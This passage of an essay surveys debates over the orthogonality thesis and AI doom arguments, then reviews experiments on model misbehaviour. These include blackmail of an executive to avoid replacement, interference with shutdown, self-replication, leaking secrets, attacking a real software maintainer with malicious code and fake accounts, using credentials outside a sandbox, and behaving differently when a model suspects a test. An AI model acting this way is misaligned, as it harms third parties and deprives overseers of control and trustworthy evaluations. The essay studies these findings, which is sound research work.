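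When someone shared *Orthogonality is expensive* on the EA Forum, a commenter objected that its thesis differed from the usual one, which holds that for any goal there could be some AI that pursues it and doesn't require that one AI could pursue them all. Another commenter thought that many arguments for doom need more than the usual thesis. They begin with a simple AI that has a silly goal and assume that it will keep the goal as it grows smarter, which may not happen if skills and goals develop together. The first commenter described a different version, in which the AI starts with a useful goal, but the goal shifts slightly as the AI improves and ends up outside the narrow range compatible with human life.

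Millidge's point therefore refutes neither form of the thesis, but it does raise a safety problem. If an AI's goal is spread through its skills, developers who discover that the goal is wrong can't simply replace it.

### Land: intelligence as its own goal

The philosopher Nick Land denies that intelligence has any goals to serve apart from its own growth. In his blog posts, he argues that the only real purposes are what Omohundro called drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's central premise: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that every final goal began as a means that grew out of proportion. Land believes that intelligence is the most important of these means, and that a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete any mind devoted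 to something else.

Land also changes the story of Gandhi and the pill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might alter his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks that anyone who refuses it trusts something above thought, and that such people will lose in the long run. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what preserving his values would mean.

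Land's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, even if the premise is true. Friendship may have begun as a means to survival, but people now want it for its own sake and will sometimes die for a friend. If means can become ends, nature has already produced many final goals other than intelligence. Pollack accepts that the premise may be right, but observes that if nature has no higher purpose, he is free to choose any goals he likes. This brings him close to the orthogonality thesis, which Land was attacking.

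### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, read Land closely and came to reject both Land's position and strong orthogonality. In 2024 she set out a view between them. She interprets the strong thesis as a claim about the length of the program needed to specify an agent:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant.

Land never stated his alternative exactly, so Taylor formulates it for him as the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her own obliqueness thesis is that both diagonality and strong orthogonality are wrong. She argues that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones, and that agents therefore don't divide neatly into values that stay the same and beliefs that converge. She says less about the weak orthogonality thesis,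 because a forecast depends on which combinations of intelligence and goals are natural, not on which are possible.

Taylor's argument from Bayesian reasoning concerns an ideal agent, one that follows the laws of probability and maximizes expected utility. The theory of such agents allows any utility function, which seems to support orthogonality, and Taylor accepts that it counts against complete convergence. But she argues that perfect rationality takes far too much computation in a complicated world, so the theory describes only the limit of intelligence. Simpler agents have values that don't fit any utility function, and as they become more intelligent, the threat of money pumps should push them toward consistency. It is therefore awkward to combine low intelligence with perfectly consistent values, or high intelligence with very inconsistent ones.

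This shows that intelligence has some connection to values, but mainly to their form. A wish for paperclips and a wish for human happiness can both be made consistent, so the argument gives no reason to expect an intelligent agent to prefer one to the other. It also relies on the coherence argument, so Thornley's objections apply here too.

Taylor adds that we can't always tell beliefs from values. Suppose Ann thinks that rain and sun are equally likely. An umbrella is worth 6 to her in the rain and nothing in the sun, while a sun hat is worth 5 in the sun and nothing in the rain. She takes the umbrella, since

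0.5 × 6 = 3 and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

Bob thinks that rain is twice as likely as sun, but he cares half as much about what happens in the rain. He compares

2/3 × 3 = 2 and 1/3 × 5 ≈ 1.67,

and takes the umbrella too. Each of Bob's totals is two thirds of Ann's, so they will agree about every other choice of this kind. Hardly anyone thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence. If we can describe the same behavior by moving part of an agent's values into its beliefs, Taylor doubts that values are independent of it either. She considers this a weaker argument, because a defender could say that only some beliefs change with intelligence and that values resemble the rest.

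Taylor explains her doubts about such a clean split using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a market in which programs bet on the statements and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so even endless computation doesn't determine their probabilities, but those probabilities still shift over time as they become consistent with others. If an agent's values also shifted without converging to a single answer, they would be oblique. Taylor thinks logical induction is the best available model of reasoning with limited resources, but it is a model of belief, and an engineer might still give an agent a goal that works differently.

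Her argument from changing concepts is more persuasive. An agent has to describe its goal in terms of what it thinks exists. Humans evolved to care about food and acceptance long before anyone knew about atoms, and physics has no term for either. An agent that replaces its picture of the world must translate its goal into the new one. If U is the old utility function and *f* is a rule that turns each state in the new picture into a state in the old, the new function is

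U′(*s*) = U(*f*(*s*)).

The difficulty is choosing *f*. MIRI researchers have worked on this, but Taylor finds the known solutions unsatisfying. She suspects that paperclips are most natural as a goal at about human-level intelligence, and seem increasingly artificial as a mind understands the world better.

Values that reuse concepts the agent already needs also take less code. Suppose a goal requires 100 bits on its own but only 40 if it reuses code from the rest of the program. If every extra bit halves the probability of a program, this reuse makes the combination of that goal and the rest of the program 2<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, times as likely. The lengths in the equation above then no longer simply add up, and the strong thesis, as Taylor understands it, fails. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* makes a cruder claim, that orthogonality is false because some goals don't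 fit into a very simple model of the world. Bostrom and Armstrong had already made an exception for goals that are too complicated for the agent.

Even so, a paperclip maximizer would still be dangerous. It might have to decide whether a bent staple counts as a paperclip, but under almost any answer it would have a use for the Earth's iron. The same uncertainty is much more serious for human values, because whether a digital copy of a person is conscious, or is the same person, could determine whether a future is wonderful or empty. A change of concepts might therefore do more damage to the goals we would like an AI to have than to the goals we fear.

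Taylor also argues that people who think hard about ethics tend to notice that cases they had treated differently are alike, and then adjust what they value. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, came to reject much of ordinary morality. It is hard to find any part of the human brain that holds our values and stays the same through such reflection. Defenders of orthogonality can reply that Singer was applying deeper values he already had, but we can't test this until someone identifies those values.

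She compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current, where it is futile either to ignore the current or to drift with it. She thinks nobody can greatly influence the far future without accepting some of the changes in values that come with greater intelligence. A project to give a superintelligence exactly the values people have now may be aiming at something that doesn't exist. She recommends first working out what advanced AI is likely to do if nobody intervenes. She roughly guesses that values are only about three degrees from full convergence with intelligence, but admits it is unclear what this number measures.

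Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these questions, replied that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those are what ours should be. He suggested that Taylor's position is closer in practice to Yudkowsky's than to Land's, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had recognized similar complications early on. Dai seems right, since a small difference in values could still decide whether anybody survives. Taylor had written that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer would agree about most things for perhaps a million years, including turning much of the Earth into computers. She added that even the friendly one would do things that few people today would accept.

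### Would selection remove the paperclip maximizer?

The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace goes further than Taylor and sides with Land in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted in April 2026. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that strange minds are possible, but denies that we should expect an AI that keeps improving itself to remain devoted to some trivial goal left over from its training.

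Lumpenspace argues that such a goal holds back the agent that has it. A paperclip maximizer has to keep "paperclip" meaningful through every change in its understanding of physics, resist improvements that would weaken its devotion, and continue to care after learning that the goal was an accident. Its rivals simply want greater intelligence and more options. If the maximizer grows by 4.9 percent per period and a rival grows by 5 percent, the ratio of the rival's size to the maximizer's increases about 2.6-fold over 1,000 periods and nearly 14,000-fold over 10,000.

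The calculation holds only if the maximizer's goal puts it at a permanent disadvantage. But keeping a definition of "paperclip" in memory might take up almost none of a planet-sized computer's capacity. A maximizer could also study science and expand for as long as this served its purpose, and start making paperclips at the end. Lumpenspace correctly replies that using intelligence as a means on one occasion doesn't show that an agent will keep doing so through endless reflection and competition, but this doesn't show that the agent will stop.

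Wanting intelligence for its own sake also has a drawback, because thinking uses energy. One commenter argued that selection therefore works against thinking more than is useful. Ants do very well with little thinking, and if energy is limited, the winners might be something like locusts, probes just clever enough to copy themselves and eat whatever they find. Others answered that intelligence also brings in energy, since humans control far more of it than any other animal, and that a group with good strategy would beat one that had only numbers. Both sides could be right in different environments, but in either case competition doesn't favor more intelligence than is useful.

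Many readers thought the essay attacked a position nobody holds. One commenter, who described their views as fairly orthodox, said that the difficulty of keeping a goal through such changes is central to the usual argument that alignment is hard. Lumpenspace replied that people seem to forget this difficulty when the goal is bad. The reply is fair, but an AI that drifts away from paperclips won't necessarily drift toward a better goal.

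Another commenter argued that even the strong thesis concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, in a universe without competitors. Competition does make some goals more common than others, but if we read Arbital's wording this way, the essay's argument about selection doesn't apply to the strong thesis, despite the essay's title. The argument still challenges anyone who uses orthogonality to predict which goals will last.

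Readers also disputed whether new concepts change goals at all. One noted that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or give up sex after a course on quantum mechanics. Another answered that people who stop believing in an all-powerful God often change their lives. Perhaps new concepts change a goal mainly when the goal depended on the old ones.

Lumpenspace considers lock-in the strongest objection. An AI with a trivial goal might need to win only once, because it could then suppress every rival before selection had time to work. Lumpenspace answers that controlling everything forever would take an enormous amount of thought. But an AI could think hard about security without valuing thought for its own sake. Selection also requires competitors, and none remain in Bostrom's most dramatic scenario.

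If lumpenspace is right, the winners will still have no particular reason to keep us alive. A machine that wants ever more intelligence has as much use for our matter and energy as one that wants paperclips, and lumpenspace told a commenter that peaceful coexistence was unlikely. Christiano had similarly judged in 2015 that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news. Lumpenspace's consolation is that a universe full of growing intelligence would not be worthless, even without humans. One critic replied that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, and that it matters which of them comes about.

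## 2016 to 2026: whether the arguments can be tested

Most of these disputes were about agents that nobody had built yet. According to Arbital in 2016, machine learning was too weak to show instrumental convergence, so a program that never resisted being switched off was no evidence either way. By 2026 companies were using language models as agents that plan, run commands and write to people, often for hours on a single task. Researchers can now watch what a model does when it meets an obstacle to finishing its task.

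Arbital describes two ways in which convergent behavior might start. A system might understand that it is a program and achieves more when it runs on more resources. Or extra computing power might lead to better results, so that training reinforces whatever the system did to get it, without the system reasoning about itself. According to the page, convergence should also grow stronger as agents become more effective, just as two strong chess programs are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way. This comes close to a testable prediction that more capable models should take the same instrumental steps more often, whatever their task, unless someone trains them not to.

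### What a test could show

No experiment on an existing model could refute weak orthogonality, and Arbital's claims about the space of possible designs are nearly as hard to refute this way. Experiments can provide evidence about the third and fourth steps of the argument for catastrophe, which are that a real AI's goals will differ from ours and that those goals will give it reasons to gain power.

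A model that breaks a rule to get past an obstacle may have a goal of its own, which it would pursue whatever people asked it to do. It may instead have no goal beyond the assigned task and break the rule as a means of completing it. Or it may have misread the rule, or be playing a role in what it takes to be a story, in which case we learn little about its goals or its choice of means.

Researchers can try to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the behavior stops when the task no longer requires it, it was probably a means of completing the task, while behavior that continues across different tasks suggests a goal. If it stops once the instructions are made clear, the model may have misread them earlier. But a model that pursues only its task might also stop, because obeying the instructions has become part of the task.

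### The book's case for alien goals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained by anything like present methods will have goals alien to ours. They describe three ways the result can differ from what was intended. Training may reward something other than what executives think they are ordering, the AI may form preferences that differ from what training rewarded, and it may satisfy those preferences in a very different way once it has more power.

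Their example is Mink, a fictional chatbot whose makers train it to delight its users. While Mink is weak, it can get delighted messages only by pleasing people. A powerful Mink would have other options, and might prefer artificial conversation partners that express delight more reliably than humans do. The argument resembles Yudkowsky's point about ice cream, but here new abilities, rather than new foods, reveal what the training produced. If this is right, we should expect an AI to behave well before it becomes powerful, whether its goals are good or bad.

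Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers will get only one try. In their view, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction before a certain point, and after that point it would succeed if it tried. Methods that people could test only on weak systems therefore have to work on a strong one the first time.

### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book offers parables in place of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and begin by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. In the chapter on misalignment, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about Mink, but find almost no research on real models. They ask for a theory with checkable claims about the systems that come before a hostile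 superintelligence, without demanding that anyone produce one.

The book's online supplement lists evidence that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness". Its examples include blackmail and scheming by Claude Opus 4, models that let a person die in a constructed scenario, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on programming tasks. It also cites antisemitic outbursts by Grok, a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and chatbots that drew users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is human behavior, since Hitler was a real person and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. They think a theory of human drives fits these examples better than a theory of alien drives.

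The critics have a point about the word "alien". A model that has read millions of stories about blackmail can produce another one without having a strange goal. But the developers didn't want human-like bad behavior either, so the list still supports the weaker claim that training produces unintended results. One commenter on the essay called the question of alien preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster. If the AI's goals were selfish and human instead of alien, the third step of the argument would change, but the danger would remain.

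Barnett and colleagues object mainly to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers kept training it until it was friendly, and that most goals that would lead an AI to act nicely would turn out badly if it pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but without specific evidence, they say, the suspicion is silly.

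It is silly because millions of people have shared cookies with coworkers, and almost none of them were poisoners. Nobody has similar experience of AIs that became powerful enough to do as they liked, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI's friendliness proves little when its makers trained for it. But their claim about "most" goals is a counting argument, with the faults described earlier, and it can't make up for our lack of experience.

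Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory "would most naturally predict" that we would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely, if ever, do. The theory doesn't predict this, because by Shulman's comparison from 2010, an AI that would almost certainly fail has no reason to try. But if the theory predicts that weak AIs will behave well, their good behavior doesn't support it either, and its defenders have to find some other observation that would count against it.

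The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes a related complaint in *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*, which suggests that people believe doom is inevitable more because the idea is compelling than because of the evidence for it. This may explain why they hold the belief, but the belief could still be true. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a LessWrong post by someone who puts the chance of doom at 2 to 20 percent, divides the arguments into two groups. Some are long lists of claims with little evidence behind them, and others start from little more than the fact that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Arguments of the second kind are almost impossible to refute, but they can't support a high probability of doom.

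Defenders replied in the comments on Barnett and colleagues' essay. One said that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated critics who accept only one kind of evidence. Another argued that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so it makes no sense to ask to see them now. If a person can think of a way for a machine to deceive its trainers, a smarter machine presumably could too. The same commenter complained that when researchers do produce bad behavior in the lab, people dismiss the setup as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behavior is possible.

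This is a good defense of taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't justify the book's statement that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. We need evidence about training to say how often it succeeds, even if reasoning can show that it might fail.

Barnett and colleagues' positive case also has weaknesses. They argue that training resembles human upbringing more than evolution, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably grow up to condemn it. But medieval Europe was such a place, and its bankers still charged interest and became very good at disguising it.

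Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp line between before and after. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and fix problems. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. This works for faults that people can see. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about dragons that roast their captors once they are grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody has any data on dragons. A better version of the story would be about an AI that learns to behave well only when someone is watching, which researchers have some data on.

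### Blackmail at an invented company

Item two on the book's list comes from the best-known experiment, which Anthropic researchers ran. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm, along with a harmless business goal. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

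The variations are more informative than the headline rates. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, the bad behavior almost disappeared. In a related experiment about leaking company secrets, a conflict of goals alone was enough to produce leaks. These results fit instrumental convergence well, because the models had an assigned goal, were given evidence that someone was about to prevent them from achieving it, and acted against that person.

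In another variation, the researchers described the replacement as sharing the model's goals. Blackmail became less common, but many models still did it, even though an agent that cared only about its assigned goal would have little reason to object to a successor that would carry on the work. Bostrom made the same point about software that can copy itself. Either these models placed some value on their own survival, or they were continuing a familiar kind of story in which a threatened machine fights back. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence about the models' own goals.

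The models may also have treated the scenario as a test. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded the scenario was a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was at stake. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap.

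Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that the setup was artificial, since the emails put the affair and the replacement side by side and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. They knew of no similar case in real use. The experiment shows that models of 2025 could, by themselves, respond to a threat with a harmful countermeasure, but not how often they would meet a situation that might lead them to do so.

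### Resisting shutdown or misreading instructions?

In mid-2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave models simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Many people took this as the first observed case of the self-preservation that Omohundro had predicted.

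Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They noticed that the prompt contained conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and didn't specify which took priority. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, they found that the model was trying to complete its assignment, and they saw no sign that it cared about its own survival. When they added to the prompt that the model must allow the shutdown even if this left the problems unfinished, every model they tested, including o3, complied every time.

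In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade's Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish followed up with more models and wordings. They report that some models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, in up to 97 percent of runs under some conditions. The results depended heavily on the wording. Models resisted more when the prompt suggested that their survival was at stake and, surprisingly, when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that normally has the most authority.

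Rajamanoharan and Nanda make a strong case that o3 had no separate desire to survive. Their finding is consistent with instrumental convergence, because a model that disables a shutdown to finish its math problems is doing on a small scale what Omohundro expected of his chess robot. More encouragingly, one clear sentence stopped it. These models mostly treated the sentence as part of the task rather than as the further obstacle it would have been to Omohundro's robot. Later results show that this doesn't hold for every model or every wording.

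### A paperclip benchmark and a villain by accident

He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure instrumental convergence directly in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They wrote several dozen tasks that might lead a model to copy itself, avoid shutdown or hide what it was doing, and had another model judge the answers. In one case, a model assigned to make money began replicating itself. Models trained mainly by reinforcement learning on results, such as OpenAI's o1, showed such behavior roughly twice as often as models trained mainly on human approval.

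This agrees with Yudkowsky's suggestion that training on outcomes makes an AI more single-minded. But the two groups of models also differ in ability and in many other aspects of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The tasks give the models their goals, so the benchmark is evidence only about the means they would use. Even that evidence is weak, because a model can describe a drastic plan that it would never carry out.

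A stranger result concerns a model's character rather than the means it uses to complete a task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending that AIs enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were disturbing, while none of the original model's were. The effect didn't appear when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

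The model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would secretly sabotage its users, and to have come to behave like that assistant in general. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce preferences nobody intended. It also supports Barnett and colleagues, because the model behaved like a stock villain from human fiction rather than something alien. OpenAI researchers later linked the effect to an internal pattern that resembles a villainous character, and found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse it.

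Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he would not have predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If a model can't learn to write bad code without becoming bad in other ways, then good behavior and competence may be linked inside it, which would make good behavior easier to instill. Critics of strong orthogonality have long suspected such a connection between skills and values. Yudkowsky's reaction also counts against the charge that he fits every observation to his theory, since he acknowledged that this result was more hopeful than he expected.

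### The incident of July 2026

The most informative test began as an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with an exercise that required the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did then, and Anthropic's safeguards for public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

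Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the exercise included an invented person. If it sincerely believed this, the incident was a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation. They removed misleading language from the summary the model would use to resume its work, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs they let the model carry on, and in others they asked it about the situation.

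After about four facts about the victim were added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs.

The result fits a model that is trying to complete an assignment much better than one with a hidden goal, which would have no special reason to stop when the assignment's rules changed. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the model was probably trying to complete the task, though they say this is hard to establish. They describe its thinking as "motivated reasoning". For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified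 15 types of bad inference like this one, all favoring the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would let the model continue.

They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever beliefs helped them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supported them. This resembles Arbital's second route, in which training reinforces a useful habit without any reasoning about power. It would also make monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would find a harmless explanation for each harmful step.

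Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common the behavior was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
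| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models with a rate of zero gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5's reasons would usually still apply if the attack became easier, while GPT-5.5's were mostly that the attack couldn't succeed. The rate for OpenAI's models then rose with each more capable model, from 0 to 7 to 32 percent, as Arbital's page would lead us to expect. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero. Mythos 5.1 was no worse at hacking than Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so a more capable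 model doesn't necessarily show more of this behavior.

GPT-6 Astra's rate is the hardest to interpret. In 89 percent of its runs, it correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behavior seriously even when a model describes everything as fake, because Mythos 5 had described a real person that way.

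Incidents of this severity seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into an outside system, so the search is weak evidence of how often a model would do so if it could.

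In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that these incidents had created. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment that pervades a model's behavior separately from misalignment that depends on context, and considers a severe, undiscovered case of pervasive misalignment very unlikely. The incidents are mainly evidence about context-dependent misalignment. A model that goes too far in hacking exercises may have no aim that persists across conversations, and the classic argument for catastrophe requires such an aim.

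### Better behavior or better guesses about tests?

The newer Claude models may have improved because training made them more careful or because they have become better at recognizing a test of their conduct. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in those of the later Claude models, which behaved much better. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between the institute and Anthropic over whether the improvement comes from awareness of testing or better training.

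In November 2026, Anthropic published figures on how often its models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that the testers had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. But more often than other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Taking an outside credential to finish a job is a means to an assigned task, so the fall from 39 percent doesn't show whether the model has goals of its own.

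The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) looked at a separate set of audits in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test appeared to affect something the model did in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

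A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the 43 percent also applied to the sandbox scenarios, and that the model always behaved well when awareness of a test influenced it. If this happened at random, the 3.1 percent came from the remaining 57 percent of scenarios, and the rate without such awareness would be

3.1/0.57 ≈ 5.4 percent,

which is still a large improvement on 39. But a model may be most suspicious exactly when a scenario offers a temptation. If it would have misbehaved in every scenario where suspicion held it back, the rate would be

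3.1 + 43 = 46.1 percent,

and there would have been no improvement at all. The truth is probably closer to the lower figure, because it would be odd if every suspicion had prevented a violation. Cheema's request is that Anthropic measure the effect and publish the result.

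## 2017 to 2026: the lists that collect the criticism

The criticism is spread over dozens of blog posts, papers and interviews, so several people have made lists of it. Each list covers only part of the argument, and which part depends largely on when its maker started it.

### The debate behind Vinding's list

Magnus Vinding, who writes about ethics and reducing suffering, began one of the earliest lists, *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List*, in December 2017 and last updated it in November 2023. Vinding (2017) explains that he made it because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* had argued at book length that AI might suddenly become far more intelligent than people, while those who doubt this usually write only an essay or a few blog posts about AI. The doubters, he says, usually think other problems matter more and write their books about those.

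"Foom" is a nickname for this sudden jump, in which an AI improves itself, uses its new ability to improve itself again, and soon surpasses everyone else. The word isn't an acronym, according to a note on LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. According to Häggström (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published these posts, with some newer material, as a free 730-page e-book.

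In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools all help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could help people make better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he saw no reason to expect anything different from AI.

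Yudkowsky thought the human brain was a better comparison, since it did allow one species to take over. He also saw nothing special about the human level of intelligence. He argued that people waste so much thought on red herrings and silly ideas that correcting this alone might speed up the thinking part of science a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he can tell when a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This is a good reply, because we can see from our flaws that a mind could be much better than ours, but not how quickly an AI could find the improvements.

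They also disagreed about the size of the jump. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to unstoppable in about a week. He put this at some sixty doublings of its abilities, or about one every three hours. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, and then growth by a factor of between a hundred and a million before the AI had advanced nanotechnology. He thought a two-year jump would support his argument just as well.

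Neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence depends on how quickly AI becomes powerful. An AI that became powerful slowly could still have an odd goal and reasons to gather resources. But the speed affects the fifth step of the argument for catastrophe, because an AI is much more likely to have no serious rivals after a sudden jump in one place. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, the AI makes haphazard changes to itself that may alter its values, until it is clever enough to fix them permanently. The values it had then would decide the future. If many AIs and their owners grew more powerful together, as Hanson expected, no single AI's goals would matter so much.

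Hanson was a milder skeptic than his place at the top of Vinding's list suggests. In a public debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he said there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on the problem.

A later LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, searches the e-book for predictions that readers could check about 15 years later. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, was not a promising route to AI. He also seems to have been right that AI would come before digital copies of human brains. Hanson was right that AI projects would settle on similar designs and share their improvements, and that computing power would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used to train AI doubled every six months,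 growing about 65,000-fold.

The post concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. That result makes a jump by one machine in a basement less plausible, but none of these predictions tests whether AIs doing AI research could suddenly speed up progress at a large company.

### How the later lists changed the subject

Vinding's list has about a hundred entries, nearly 40 of them by Hanson. It includes blog posts, work by economists and philosophers, and a link to Alexander Kruel's older index of critiques. Vinding doesn't agree with everything on the list, and warns that some of the psychologist Steven Pinker's arguments are bad enough to make skeptics look ignorant. Some of the listed writers think only that a sudden jump is less likely than other scenarios.

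Grace made a much shorter list for AI Impacts in August 2022, ten weeks before she published her own counterarguments. *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (Grace, 2022) has five entries and a note that the page is incomplete. Two entries are Garfinkel's talk and interview, and another is the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, although Yudkowsky argued in it that AI is dangerous.

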